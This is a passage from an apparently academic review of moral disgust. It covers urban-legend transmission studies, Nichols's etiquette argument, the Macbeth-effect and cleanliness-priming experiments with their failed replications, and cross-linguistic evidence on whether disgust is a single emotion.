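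The second study was a better test because the researchers varied how disgusting each story was. They gave 42 students 12 legends, each in a mildly, moderately or highly disgusting version. In one legend, a man finds a dead rat in his soda. He smells it in time in the mild version, drinks some of the soda in the moderate one, and also swallows pieces of the rat in the highly disgusting one. On a seven-point scale, students' willingness to pass on the highly disgusting versions was 0.71 points higher than for the mild ones, even though they found the highly disgusting versions less plausible. The moderately disgusting versions scored only 0.07 points higher than the mild ones. Students were more willing to pass on the highly disgusting version than the mild one for ten of the 12 legends.

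People may not do what they say they would, so the third study looked at where 76 of the legends had appeared on ten websites. The researchers counted how many kinds of disgusting material each contained, such as contact with bodily fluids or eating something unsuitable. Each additional kind raised the chance of the legend appearing on one more site by about 20 per cent. All 76 legends contained something disgusting, so Heath and colleagues could not say whether disgusting legends spread better than others.

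Passing something on also requires remembering it, so Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas (2014) divided transmission into three phases: choosing what to read or hear, remembering it, and choosing what to pass on (reviewed in Stubbersfield, 2022). They tested remembering with retelling chains, in which each person reads a story and writes it down from memory for the next. Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn, in *Chicken Tumours and a Fishy Revenge*, report that the more disgusting stories had an advantage in all three phases. In the third phase, however, amusement and surprise received higher ratings than disgust.

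Stubbersfield and his co-authors then tested whether disgust was special. They had 120 people retell four legends in 40 chains of three. Two of the legends had scored high for emotion. In one, a woman eats a chicken burger and learns that the "mayonnaise" was pus from a tumour. In the other, a man at dinner with his girlfriend's parents slips away and farts through the serving hatch, thinking it is an open window. The two less emotional legends were about steroids in chicken wings and a woman who hides fish in her boyfriend's car.

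People recalled the two emotional legends more accurately, and it made no difference whether the emotion was positive or negative. The fish legend scored low for emotion even though it describes a car that stinks of rot, so a disgusting detail isn't enough to make a story moving. But there were only two legends of each kind, so something else about the emotional ones could have made them easier to remember.

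These studies support part of Nichols's mechanism. Disgust helps people remember material and makes them want to repeat it, but so do other strong emotions. The studies don't show that disgust helps people keep a rule. Someone who enjoys telling the story about the rat isn't trying to change anyone's behavior, whereas a rule of etiquette has to change what people do at dinner.

### Did the disgust come first?

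Elias's history is a problem for Nichols's explanation. If Europeans gradually became disgusted by things that had not bothered them before, some rules may have produced the disgust that now seems to explain why those rules survived. Children who grow up with a rule against blowing their noses on the tablecloth will probably find the act disgusting. A modern reader who sorts Erasmus's rules by how disgusting the forbidden acts seem may therefore be sorting them partly by which rules survived.

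The best defence is to count only things that disgust people almost everywhere, such as mucus and faeces. This helps, but people can be disgusted by mucus without objecting to a particular way of getting rid of it. In 1885, the German manners writer Christoph Höflinger was still telling his readers to use only a handkerchief. He thought this took courage and self-mastery, so disgust had apparently not yet made the rule easy to follow.

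Survival is also hard to define. The rule about wiping a spoon before passing it to a neighbour is gone because people no longer share spoons, but the aversion behind it has probably become stronger. Most people now would be more disgusted by a shared spoon than Erasmus's readers were. The three-finger rule, by contrast, disappeared because people started using forks.

Modern etiquette manuals don't establish whether these rules have survived. In *The Decline in Shared Collective Conscience*, Abrutyn and Carter compared past and present American manuals to test Émile Durkheim's theory that norms become more general and abstract as societies become more complex. They thought the changes they found reflected a wider shift in norms. If manuals have replaced detailed instructions with general principles, a rule they omit may still be in force. For example, a manual may leave out the rule against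 blowing one's nose on the tablecloth because adults already know it.

### One book, and rules that need no disgust

Nichols's evidence would be stronger if it came from more than one book. *An Unexpected Audience* (2012) quotes Erasmus's warning that only "wolves or gluttons" reach for the food as soon as they sit down, and reports that Elias thought Erasmus was writing for noble boys and the sons of princes. Rules for young nobles may have lasted because other people wanted to look noble. This alone would not favour rules against disgusting acts over other rules, but it could if upper-class readers used bodily restraint in particular to set themselves apart. The obvious next step is to repeat the comparison with Della Casa's book and with manuals for less privileged readers.

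Even within one book, counting rules overstates the evidence. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage on Elias that Ellopos reprints, observes that about three dozen such rules follow from a few principles, such as controlling one's appetites and not acting like a peasant. If a society keeps one of these principles, a dozen rules may survive together, and they would then be closer to one piece of evidence for Nichols's claim than to twelve.

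Many norms survive without disgust. Drivers keep to one side of the road to avoid crashing, and tax laws last because states enforce them. In *Disgust as Heuristic*, Fischer lists acts that people disapprove of without much disgust, including not declaring tips, taking office supplies home and passing on gossip after promising not to. These examples are compatible with Nichols's claim that emotion makes a rule more likely to survive, since rules can also last for other reasons. Many people also break the rules on Fischer's list, as one might expect if breaking them feels only slightly wrong.

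A norm can collapse even when disgust once supported it. Clark and Fessler (2015), in *The Role of Disgust in Norms, and of Norms in Disgust Research*, point out that disgust once supported American laws against interracial marriage. Today even most conservative Americans approve of such marriages, and the laws themselves disgust people. One counterexample doesn't refute the claim that disgust makes a norm more likely to survive, but it does suggest that disgust protects a norm only while people still feel it, and disgust at a kind of marriage is much easier to lose than disgust at mucus.

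### Would hygiene explain it as well?

Many of the acts that Erasmus forbade spread germs, so his rules may have survived because they kept people healthy, with disgust playing no part. Pinker cites Elias's observation that etiquette books rarely mentioned health or hygiene, so early readers probably didn't follow the rules for medical reasons. But a rule can protect people who don't know that it does. Families that kept their spoons clean might have lost fewer children and so passed on their manners to more of them. Once doctors understood germs, people also had a deliberate reason to keep such rules. Most British buses still had "No Spitting" signs in the 1960s, so the authorities evidently did not trust disgust alone to stop people from spitting.

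The two explanations are hard to separate because disgust responds to signs of infection. In the retelling study, people remembered legends slightly less well when they contained more information relevant to survival, but they remembered emotional legends well. This is weak evidence against the idea that people remember useful warnings better, but not against the idea that healthier families passed on their manners.

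A better test would use acts that are disgusting or dangerous, but not both. Erasmus advised boys not to fart loudly and to cover the sound with a cough. Farting in company is still bad manners, although it is unlikely to make anyone ill. Shaking hands spreads infection, but it disgusts few people and remains polite. Both examples favour Nichols, but two hand-picked examples are weak evidence. Researchers would need to take the forbidden acts from several old manuals and rate separately how disgusting and how infectious each one is. If hygiene explains which rules lasted, rules against dangerous but inoffensive acts should have survived better than rules against disgusting but harmless ones.

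## Washing after wrongdoing: the metaphor account and its failed replications

People wash for religious reasons as well as for hygiene. Muslims wash before they pray, Christians baptise people to wash away their sins, and the ancient Egyptians rinsed corpses before burial. These rites would make sense if people came to feel disgust at wrongdoing and still felt contaminated by what disgusted them, because people who feel contaminated want to wash. But people may instead connect sin with dirt because they find goodness easier to think about when they picture it as cleanliness, which wouldn't require any emotion to have taken on a new function.

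Psychologists have tested this idea by asking whether guilt makes people want to wash, and whether washing then eases the guilt. A few small experiments in the 2000s suggested that both were true, but the largest attempts to repeat them have found no effect.

### Morality as cleanliness

The idea comes from conceptual metaphor theory, which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson set out in books published in 1980 and 1999. *Grounded procedures* (Lee and Schwarz, 2021) summarizes the theory as saying that people understand abstract subjects through physical ones they know from early life. A child knows about dirt, for example, long before it can reason about morality. If the two come up together often enough, as when a parent scolds a muddy child, the child starts to apply what it knows about dirt to morality. Dirt comes from contact, spoils something clean and washes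 off, so people who think of morality this way will expect a wrong to leave a stain on the wrongdoer that something can remove.

Lakoff and Johnson's main evidence is language. Politicians promise to clean up a town, and sinners pray for a pure heart. The pattern also appears in Mandarin, where "a pair of dirty hands" means a thief. Because such phrases form a system, Lakoff and Johnson take them as evidence of how people think about morality, not just how they talk about it.

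If Lakoff and Johnson are right, people applied their ideas about dirt to wrongdoing, so someone could think of fraud as a stain without feeling sick. If disgust itself was co-opted, wrongdoing became a new trigger for a response that includes nausea and withdrawal. The metaphor should also apply to any wrong, whereas disgust should matter only for wrongs that disgust people.

The metaphor account predicts that thinking about a misdeed should bring washing to mind and make it more attractive, and that washing should make people feel or judge as though some of the wrong had gone. An account based on disgust could predict the same things, since washing relieves physical disgust and might relieve moral disgust too. The psychologists who ran the best-known experiments appealed to both ideas, so even clear positive results would not have shown which account was right.

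### Lady Macbeth in the laboratory

In Shakespeare's *Macbeth*, Lady Macbeth tries to scrub an imaginary bloodstain from her hands after the murder of King Duncan. In *Washing Away Your Sins*, Zhong and Liljenquist (2006) reported four studies on what they named the "Macbeth effect", a need to cleanse oneself after a threat to one's moral purity.

In the first study, 60 people described either a good or a bad deed they had done and then completed six word fragments. Three of the fragments could become cleaning words. For example, W--H could be "wash" or "wish". People who had described a bad deed produced 1.43 cleaning words on average, compared with 0.90 for those who had described a good one.

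In the second study, twenty-seven people copied out a first-person story by hand, supposedly for research on handwriting and personality. The narrator either helped a colleague or sabotaged him. Participants then rated ten products, and those who had copied the sabotage story found soap, toothpaste, disinfectant and other cleaning products more desirable. The stories made no difference to ratings of other products, such as batteries and chocolate bars.

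In the third study, 32 people recalled a good or bad deed and then chose a free gift. Two thirds of those who had recalled a bad deed took an antiseptic wipe instead of a pencil, but only one third of the others did. (The paper lists 16 people in each group, which can't produce exact thirds. The nearest possible split is 11 to 5.)

Only the fourth study tested whether washing helps. All 45 participants described a bad deed, and 22 of them then cleaned their hands with a wipe. When the researchers asked for unpaid help with a desperate graduate student's project, 74 per cent of those who had not cleaned their hands volunteered, but only 41 per cent of those who had. Zhong and Liljenquist concluded that the wipe had restored people's sense of being moral, so they had less need to make up for what they had done.

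Another explanation is that cleaning their hands made people less helpful whatever they had recalled. A group that recalled a good deed would have helped to rule this out, but the fourth study didn't have one. The evidence about guilt was weaker still. Participants' average rating of six "moral emotions", including guilt, shame and disgust, was 1.75 after washing and 2.23 without it. Zhong and Liljenquist used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and got a *p*-value of 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05. An ordinary two-tailed test would have given about 0.09.

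### Clean hands and lenient judgments

Two years later, the psychologists Schnall, Benton and Harvey asked whether cleanliness changes how people judge others. Because earlier experiments had suggested that disgust makes moral judgments harsher, they expected feeling clean to make them milder.

In the first experiment, 40 British students unscrambled sentences, which for half of them contained words about cleanliness and purity. All then judged six stories about wrongdoing. Those who had read the clean words were more lenient by 0.60 standard deviations, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Only the story about sexual gratification with a kitten showed a significant difference by itself. In the second experiment, 43 people watched a disgusting clip from the film *Trainspotting*, and 21 of them then washed their hands. Those who washed were more lenient by 0.85 standard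 deviations, a large effect.

A 2010 paper by Zhong and two other colleagues reported the reverse, that people made to feel clean judged social issues more harshly. The researchers reasoned that someone who feels clean feels virtuous, and so looks down on others. This reading of the metaphor is just as natural. If "clean" means "good", washing could make other people's behaviour seem better, or make it seem worse by comparison with one's own. Because the metaphor fits either result, neither is strong evidence for it.

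### Bigger samples

Earp, Everett and colleagues, who had taken the Macbeth effect for granted in earlier work, began the studies in *Out, damned spot* (2014) to see whether guilt also makes people want organic food or products associated with self-control. When their pilot study failed to find even the original effect, they asked Zhong for his materials and repeated the product study three times.

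In the story, a junior lawyer finds a document that a rival needs, and either shreds it or leaves it on the rival's desk. The researchers tested 153 British students, then 156 Americans online, then 286 people in India, where purity is prominent in moral thinking. None of the groups rated cleaning products significantly higher after the story of sabotage than after the story of help, and the Indian participants rated them slightly lower.

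*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), an international project that repeated 28 psychological findings, included a much larger test. In the original study, participants rated cleaning products an average of 4.95 out of 7 after the unethical story and 3.75 after the ethical one. Among the 7,001 people in the new test, the average was 3.95 after both. The project reproduced 15 of its 28 findings, some more strongly than the original studies had, so the participants weren't simply ignoring their instructions.

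Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, repeated both leniency experiments with Schnall's own materials. They preregistered the work, publishing their plan before collecting data. Their samples were large enough for a 99 per cent chance of detecting effects as big as the originals. Neither the cleanliness words nor handwashing made any difference. The table gives each effect in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean an effect in the direction the original researchers predicted.

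| Prediction | Original study | Later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an unethical story makes cleaning products more desirable | 27 people: 1.02 | Earp and colleagues, 153 people in Britain: 0.00; 156 in the United States: 0.13; 286 in India: −0.22. Klein and colleagues, 7,001 people: 0.00 |
| Words about cleanliness make judgments more lenient | 40 people: 0.60 | Johnson and colleagues, 208 people: 0.01 |
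| Washing hands makes judgments more lenient | 43 people: 0.85 | Johnson and colleagues, 126 people: −0.01 |

In her reply, *Clean Data*, Schnall objected that many of the American students had judged the stories as severely as the scale allowed. If their real opinions were harsher than the top of the scale, a small softening wouldn't show. This is a reasonable worry about the replications, but it doesn't strengthen the original evidence. If ceiling effects made the new data uninformative, the claim would still rest on two experiments with 83 people in total, one of which narrowly missed significance.

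In a different paper, *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?*, Huang (2014) proposed that clean words affect moral judgments only in people who aren't paying much attention. An online study of 214 people supported this, and in two further studies the effect appeared when people put in little effort but tended to reverse when they put in more. That would explain why careful participants showed no effect. However, an entry of the same name in the replication record kept by FORRT, an open-science group, lists two later attempts to repeat Huang's result, and both failed.

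The full record for Schnall's experiments looks more even. FORRT's *With a Clean Conscience* counts three failures, three successes and one unclear result. But one of the successes is Huang's, and another is an unpublished study of 60 people. Johnson and colleagues point out that the unpublished result was not significantly different from zero. The count gives that study as much weight as one with 208 people.

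### Soap and second thoughts

The psychologists Spike Lee and Norbert Schwarz, whose summary of Lakoff and Johnson appears above, think researchers have focused too much on morality. In their earlier paper, *Washing Away Postdecisional Dissonance*, they suggested that washing removes traces of the past in general, as in the phrase "wiping the slate clean".

They tested this with a choice that had nothing to do with right and wrong. After choosing between two music albums they like about equally, people tend to rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower, which helps to settle any doubts. In an experiment with 40 people, those who only looked at a bottle of hand soap after choosing showed this change, but those who tried out the soap did not, as if they no longer needed to justify their choice.

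The Social Sciences Replication Project repeated this experiment and 20 others from *Science* and *Nature*. Eight of the 21 failed to replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). FORRT's *Washing Away Postdecisional Dissonance* reports that the soap experiment was one of them and still failed after a second round of data collection. The effect was close to zero with 123 people (*r* = −0.07) and with 286 (*r* = −0.05).

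Lee and Schwarz responded that the new participants had seen reminders of their earlier ratings while making the later ones, which may have prevented the soap from having an effect. They also combined all the studies of this effect and found a small average benefit of 0.20 standard deviations. But that average includes their own original experiments, which are the ones in doubt.

### Washing as separation

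By 2021, Lee and Schwarz had developed the idea into a theory of "grounded procedures". They propose that physically separating dirt from the body by washing also helps people mentally separate themselves from a recent experience, which then affects them less. Throwing something away or sealing it in an envelope should do the same.

The theory predicts that people can also wash away something good. In one experiment Lee and Schwarz cite, gamblers who had been losing bet less in the next round, and gamblers who had been winning bet more. Washing their hands removed both tendencies, as if it had rinsed off good luck as well as bad. Neither disgust nor a metaphor about moral purity would lead anyone to expect this. Lee and Schwarz still expect bad experiences to make people want to wash more than good ones do, because people generally try to get away from bad things.

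Lee and Schwarz present their theory as an addition to the metaphor and disgust accounts. But if they are right, the washing experiments are weaker evidence that disgust spread to morality, because a wipe relieves guilt in the same way that it removes a winning streak, so its effect isn't specific to wrongdoing. Tybur and Lieberman (2021), in *Considerations of the proximate mechanisms and ultimate functions of disgust*, objected that Lee and Schwarz had set aside recent theories of disgust too quickly.

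A more basic question is whether the effect exists. Lee and Schwarz relied on a then-unpublished meta-analysis of more than 500 effects from over 200 experiments, which found a small to medium average effect. To check whether this was only because journals prefer positive results, they calculated that it would take several hundred thousand unpublished studies with no effect to make the average non-significant. They also pointed out that some replications had succeeded but received less attention than the failures.

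Ropovik, Sparacio and IJzerman (2021), in *The lack of robust evidence for cleansing effects*, replied that the successful replications look suspicious. A large proportion of the significant results had *p*-values just under 0.05. A real effect should produce many values far below that, but values tend to cluster just under 0.05 when researchers try several analyses and report whichever one works. Ropovik and his colleagues concluded that selective reporting was the most likely explanation and saw no need for a new theory. They also concluded that Lee and Schwarz's kind of meta-analysis would probably find an effect even if none existed.

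Ross, van Aert and colleagues (2021), in *The role of meta-analysis and preregistration in assessing the evidence*, added that the calculation about unpublished studies is unreliable when effects vary as much as these do. They would give most weight to preregistered studies, which leave researchers less room to choose a convenient analysis. Of the 22 replications with results that Lee and Schwarz discussed, only Johnson's two experiments and the two rounds of the soap study were preregistered, and all four found effects close to zero. Ross and colleagues compared this with research on whether reminders of money change people's behaviour. A meta-analysis of 246 such studies found an average effect of 0.31, but the 47 that were preregistered averaged 0.01.

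The meta-analysis appeared in full as *Wipe it off* (2024), with 551 effects from 42,793 participants. The average effect was 0.315 standard deviations before correcting for publication bias. Eight methods of assessing and correcting for the bias produced estimates from 0.103 to 0.331, so depending on the method, either most of the effect is an artefact or none of it is. The paper acknowledges mixed replicability and recommends that future studies be preregistered. It also combines so many kinds of experiment that its average is weak evidence about guilt in particular. Siev, Zuckerman and Siev (2018), in *The Relationship Between Immorality And Cleansing*, asked more narrowly whether thinking about unethical events makes people prefer cleaning products. The effect was 0.17 across 15 studies, but only a non-significant 0.07 in studies from independent laboratories.

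The critics have the stronger argument. When many small, flexible experiments find sizable effects and a few large ones with fixed plans find little, the most likely explanation is that the small ones are wrong. Lee and Schwarz could still be right about some kinds of washing. Showing this would take a large preregistered study that finds an effect, which would be stronger evidence than a few hundred more effects from small, flexible experiments.

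### Guilt, purity and the history of disgust

The failed replications most damage the claim that a reminder of wrongdoing makes people want to clean themselves. With 7,001 participants, Klein and colleagues could rule out all but a tiny effect of copying out a story about someone else's misdeed. Copying a story is admittedly far milder than murdering a king, but the original study reported a very large effect from the same procedure.

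Whether washing relieves guilt is less settled, because the biggest studies didn't test it. FORRT's *Washing Away Your Sins* lists four failed replications of Zhong and Liljenquist's work and one success, in which cleaning relieved moral emotions and reduced willingness to help among people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A Spanish replication found an effect on volunteering of 0.72, close to the original 0.78, but its samples were small. A larger American replication found an effect of only 0.23. Nobody has shown that washing does nothing for guilt, but the positive evidence comes from a 45-person study with a borderline result and from patients who may respond to washing differently from other people. Preregistered tests of other supposed effects of hand-washing have also failed. It would be unwise to base any theory of disgust on the claim that washing relieves guilt.

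People do speak of dirty hands and clean records, and the failed replications don't change that. They weaken the stronger claim that these phrases reveal a connection that is active whenever people think about right and wrong. English speakers also talk about "grasping" ideas, but nobody takes this as evidence that they move their fingers when they understand something. A metaphor may have helped earlier speakers understand morality and then become an ordinary expression that later speakers memorize. Religious washing doesn't need an automatic connection either. A convert may feel relieved after baptism because he believes God has forgiven him, and washing with soap in a laboratory doesn't involve that belief.

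Earp and colleagues cautioned that their results did not rule out a relationship between moral and physical purity. Claims about the history of disgust are mostly about how people react to others who do wrong, whereas the Macbeth effect is about how people deal with threats to their own moral standing. The failed replications remove a piece of evidence for the co-option account, but the account never depended on it. Kelly could give up every washing experiment and still argue that disgust came to enforce norms of purity. The ginger study is also unaffected, because it tested nausea rather than cleanliness.

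## The word disgust across languages: is there one thing to repurpose?

The co-option story assumes that disgust was already a definite thing, with its own causes and effects, before anyone directed it at wrongdoers. Some psychologists instead think people assemble disgust, like every other emotion, from general feelings and learned ideas. If they are right, there was no existing disgust system to repurpose for moral judgment.

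### Emotions as recipes

Psychologists call this view constructionism, and its best-known defender is Lisa Feldman Barrett. On this view, emotions have two ingredients. One is "core affect", or how good or bad people feel and how worked up they are. The other is conceptual knowledge, such as what people have learned about situations that cause anger or fear. An unpleasant, agitated feeling becomes fear if a person is thinking about danger, and anger if they are thinking about an insult. *A Constructionist Review of Morality and Emotions* (Cameron, Lindquist and Gray, 2015) compares this to baking. Flour, butter, sugar, salt and yeast can make either croissants or bagels, and croissants are real even though they have no special ingredient.

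The main argument for constructionism is that emotions vary so much. According to *Using the theory of constructed emotion*, brain scans, face-coding systems and bodily measurements have not revealed a "fingerprint" for any emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on faces and found that people make the expected face for disgust and other emotions more often than chance, but that expressions vary a great deal between cultures and situations. Someone who feels disgust might laugh at a crude film, retch at the smell of vomit or run from a sexual partner with open sores.

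### One emotion for each kind of wrong?

Cameron and his co-authors criticise a 1999 theory by Rozin, Haidt and two colleagues. The theory links contempt to offences against the community, anger to violations of individual rights, and disgust to offences against purity or the sacred. Cameron's team reviewed 25 articles on such links and found no clear evidence that any emotion is specific to one kind of offence.

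In the 1999 experiments, 79 per cent of participants chose the word "disgust" for purity offences, and 71 per cent chose the disgusted face. But they could choose only one emotion, so anyone who felt both disgust and anger had to leave one out. When later researchers let people rate both, the ratings tended to rise and fall together, with correlations of up to 0.82. Cameron's team reanalysed the phone survey of everyday moral events described earlier and found that impure acts provoked no more disgust than harmful ones.

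Only one experiment in the review both compared equally unpleasant emotions and seemed to show a specific link. People who heard someone vomiting judged purity offences more harshly, while those who heard an irritating noise judged harmful acts more harshly. But the purity offences involved cannibalism and eating a dead dog, so the sound of vomiting may simply have made people think about mouths and stomachs.

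The high correlations are less damaging than Cameron's team suggests. Height and weight are correlated too, but they are different things, and a theft could easily make someone both angry and disgusted. Kelly's co-opt thesis also doesn't require disgust to belong to one kind of offence, so it allows for disgust at theft as well as at sacrilege. The review is therefore a bigger problem for Rozin and Haidt, who connect moral disgust specifically to purity. The constructionists' more general claim that disgust has no mechanism of its own does threaten Kelly's thesis.

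### Korean, Malayalam and Hindi

If people build disgust partly from a learned concept, it may differ between speakers of different languages. In *The Words for Disgust in English, Korean, and Malayalam Question Its Homogeneity*, Han, Kollareth and Russell (2016) asked 30 native speakers each of English, Korean and Malayalam (the main language of Kerala, in southern India) to rate their reactions to stories about events that cause anger, fear, sadness or disgust. The ratings differed significantly by language only for the disgust stories.

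The English word *disgust* covered reactions to bad tastes, sources of infection, blood and injury, sex, and moral violations. *Grima*, a paper about a Spanish emotion word, reports that the Korean translation covered only bad tastes, infection, and blood and injury, and that the Malayalam translation covered none of the five.

Two of the three researchers also compared English with Hindi and Malayalam in four studies, with 93, 90, 180 and 960 participants. English speakers used "disgust" for both unclean substances and moral violations, but the standard Hindi and Malayalam translations referred mainly to moral violations. The words also fell short of the threshold for equivalence, a correlation of at least 0.80 between languages in ratings of emotional faces. These results partly conflict with the smaller study, in which the Malayalam word did not cover moral violations either. The choice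 of stories or translations may explain the difference. In both cases, though, the standard translation of "disgust" did not describe well what people feel about rotting meat.

One argument that moral disgust must be more than a figure of speech is that many languages have a single word for disgust at both bodily and moral offences. Rozin and colleagues list nine such languages, but six of them (English, French, German, Spanish, Russian and Bengali) are Indo-European. The nine are therefore not independent cases, which weakens the argument.

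Jackson, Watts and colleagues' *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* examines which emotions share a word in 2,474 languages. The patterns varied considerably, but they were more similar in language families that were geographically close. Some of the languages on Rozin's list may therefore have inherited or borrowed the overlap. A dictionary entry that covers both kinds of offence also doesn't show that speakers commonly use the word for both.

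### Separating the wrong from the dirt

Even within English, "disgust" may name more than one reaction. As described earlier, people tend to match the "sick face" to physical disgust and the standard disgust face to moral offences. Yoder, Widen and Russell tested this in *The word disgust may refer to more than one emotion* (2016), first with 44 people and then with another 120. They found that people most often chose an angry face for moral violations when one was available.

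Yoder and her co-authors conclude that physical and moral disgust are separate emotions if a facial expression is part of an emotion. Constructionists such as Barrett can't easily use this argument, because they deny that an emotion has a fixed facial expression. If they are right, the number of expressions is not evidence of the number of emotions.

A better test would hold the offence constant and change only whether it is dirty. *Disgust and the Sacred* (Kollareth and Russell, 2019) used four versions of each of eight stories. In one story, a man uses a precious artwork as a doorstop, urinates on it, uses a silver crucifix as a doorstop, or urinates on the crucifix. Eighty American students and 80 Malayalam-speaking students in Kerala rated how an onlooker would feel, on a scale from 0 to 7. The ratings included "grossed out" because earlier research had found that English speakers use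 it more specifically for dirty things.

| Version of the story | Anger | Disgust | Grossed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither dirty nor sacrilegious | 2.49 | 2.10 | 1.12 |
| Dirty only | 3.05 | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| Sacrilegious only | 3.42 | 2.63 | 1.29 |
| Both | 3.86 | 3.64 | 3.43 |

Sacrilege increased anger and, to a lesser extent, disgust, but had no significant effect on feeling grossed out. Kollareth and Russell then gave new stories to 240 American and Indian Christians and asked how they themselves felt. Again, being grossed out was never the strongest reaction to sacrilege that involved no source of infection.

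This is a serious problem for Rozin and Haidt, who regard sacrilege as real moral disgust. They could object that "grossed out" has its own limits, since a person might feel sick at seeing a crucifix used as a doorstop but find the phrase too slangy or too physical for the occasion. Measuring appetite or nausea would avoid relying on the choice of words.

Rottman and Young (2014) argue that a defence against infection can't account for everything people call disgusting. Their examples include hypocrisy, environmental damage, other religions' sacred texts and being French-Canadian. They also found that people considered suicide more disgusting if they thought it tainted the soul. The suicide result is interesting, but the other examples could support the opposite conclusion, since someone who calls French-Canadians disgusting may just dislike them.

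Mary Kayyal and three colleagues reached this conclusion about most moral disgust in *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* (2015). In their first study, more disgusting acts also seemed more immoral, but the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.22 once the researchers allowed for anger. They suspected that the remaining link came from blood, saliva and sex in the stories.

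In a second study, they therefore gave 90 students 22 stories that separated immorality from possible infection. One described a nurse changing an elderly patient's soiled sheets, which is disgusting but admirable. Average disgust was 1.9 on a seven-point scale for stories with a possible source of infection and 0.2 for stories without one. Across all 22 stories, disgust was almost unrelated to immorality (0.08).

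The students could choose only one emotion per story, however, and the researchers scored disgust as zero whenever a student chose something else. A student who was furious at a theft and slightly disgusted by it would have counted as not disgusted. Cameron's team found the same flaw in the 1999 experiments, and here it leads to an underestimate of disgust. The second study therefore shows only that disgust is rarely people's main reaction to a clean offence, not that they feel none. Kollareth and Russell avoided this problem by letting people rate every emotion.

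### A vague word and a real mechanism

The simplest reply to the language studies is that a mechanism can exist without a good word for it. "Jade" refers to two different minerals, but both are real. In a paper on how people learn moral disgust, Aznar notes that the anthropologist Alan Fiske warns against a "lexical fallacy" and suggests that an everyday word such as "disgust" may refer to several things that scientists should keep apart. On this view, the Malayalam results show that "disgust" is a bad scientific label, not that people in Kerala lack a defence against infection.

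Core disgust also has recognisable features, including nausea, a typical facial expression, withdrawal and a sense of contamination. The brain pattern that Gan and colleagues found suggests core disgust is more than general unpleasantness.

In this profile, the sound of retching is a more reliable sign of disgust across cultures than the wrinkled-nose face. A Penn State textbook describes a study in which 83 per cent of Spaniards picked that face for disgust, but only 25 per cent of Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea did. Even a correct match would not prove much, because *Pain and Disgust* found that people in pain make mostly the same facial movements as disgusted people. The textbook also reports that when listeners matched sounds to stories, between 53 and 100 per cent matched retching to the disgust story, depending on the country, where guessing would give 25 per cent. But when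 researchers played "ewww" and let people name the emotion themselves, about 59 per cent of listeners in Boston recognised disgust and none of the Himba listeners in Namibia did. People everywhere retch when they have eaten something bad, whereas "ewww" may be partly a convention.

The third reply is that animals and infants reject bitter liquids without having any concept of disgust. Strohminger regards such reactions as fragments of the disgust system, but she doesn't think they add up to a single emotion with a core. She describes human disgust as a "nebula" without definite boundaries.

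A constructionist can accept all these fragments and still deny that any of them is an emotion. On this view, gagging is a reflex, and it becomes disgust only when a person interprets it as disgust. The dispute is then partly about what to call an emotion, and the co-option account doesn't depend on the answer, because a gag reflex can acquire a new use whether or not it counts as an emotion by itself. The account does need evidence that some built-in part, such as nausea or withdrawal, operates when people react to a wrong. The three replies make a good case that such parts exist, but not that they always work together, and the separation between nausea and crawling skin suggests that they don't always.

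The replies also raise the standard for moral disgust. The philosopher Mara Bollard argues in *Is There Such a Thing as Genuinely Moral Disgust?* that real moral disgust must resemble ordinary disgust closely enough to count as disgust and respond to what makes the act wrong. Disgust at the blood in a murder meets only the first condition, while anger at the injustice meets only the second. She doubts anyone has shown a reaction that meets both.

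### Co-option without a fixed emotion

If constructionists are right, the co-option account needs to be revised. One way is to say that people extended the concept of disgust. Children hear English-speaking adults call fraud disgusting and learn to put it in the same category as rotten food. Later, when they feel bad about a fraud, they interpret the feeling as disgust and may expect to find the fraudster repellent. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* explains that people learn such concepts from their own experience and from others. Lindquist and colleagues (2022) add that emotion concepts can evolve culturally as people pass them on.

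This would still be co-option, but of an idea. The idea would have a history, because each generation learns it from the last, but every child would have to make the change again. Natural selection would have provided only general abilities, such as feeling bad and learning categories. Speakers of a language with a narrower concept might never make the change. Rozin and Haidt could accept much of this, since they already give culture a large role, but they would have to give up the special link between disgust and purity. Kelly would have to give up more, because his theory depends on an evolved system that brings nausea and contamination thinking with it.

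The other option is that only a general aversion is involved. People feel bad about rotten food and about fraud, and English happens to have a strong word that fits both. In that case, nothing specific to disgust acquired a new function. Kayyal and her colleagues lean this way and argue that the association they found is too weak to need an evolutionary explanation.

Showing that children learn what to be disgusted by doesn't settle which account is right, because Kelly also thinks people learn this. But if fraud becomes a new trigger for an old mechanism, it should also produce the bodily response, whereas if people extend the concept of disgust to fraud, they bring to it whatever their culture associates with the word.

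### Testing bilingual speakers

Cameron's team proposes an experiment that would put people in a good, bad or neutral mood and prompt them to think about disgust, anger or something unrelated. The participants would then judge harmful acts, impure acts and matters unrelated to morality. If disgust has a special link with purity, a bad mood combined with thoughts of disgust should make people judge impure acts in particular more harshly. If the influence is general, a bad mood should make them judge everything more harshly.

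The design deals with the problems in earlier studies, but it assumes that a bad mood plus thoughts of disgust amounts to disgust. Anyone who believes in a separate mechanism will reply that the participants were never disgusted. The experiment also tests how emotions affect moral judgment, not whether wrongdoing sets off an old bodily response.

Comparing speakers of different languages would be a more direct test. Researchers could take people who speak Malayalam or English but not both, describe a theft or an act of sacrilege that involves no dirt, and then measure their appetite and their willingness to handle the offender's laundered clothes. If wrongdoing triggers an evolved mechanism whatever people call it, both groups should eat less and avoid the clothes. If English speakers have merely extended a concept, they should react more strongly. To test for general aversion, researchers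 could add a story about something equally unpleasant but blameless, such as a painful accident. If that story reduces appetite just as much, the reaction to the theft should not be called disgust.

A difference between the two groups could have many causes besides language, including religion and diet, so testing bilingual speakers would be a useful check. The same people could hear one story in English and a similar one in Malayalam a few weeks apart. If only the English version put them off the clothes, that would be strong evidence for the concept account. If both versions did, the result would be harder to interpret, because people who have learned the English concept may apply it in both languages.

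## Meat and the new vegetarian: how an idea comes to trigger disgust

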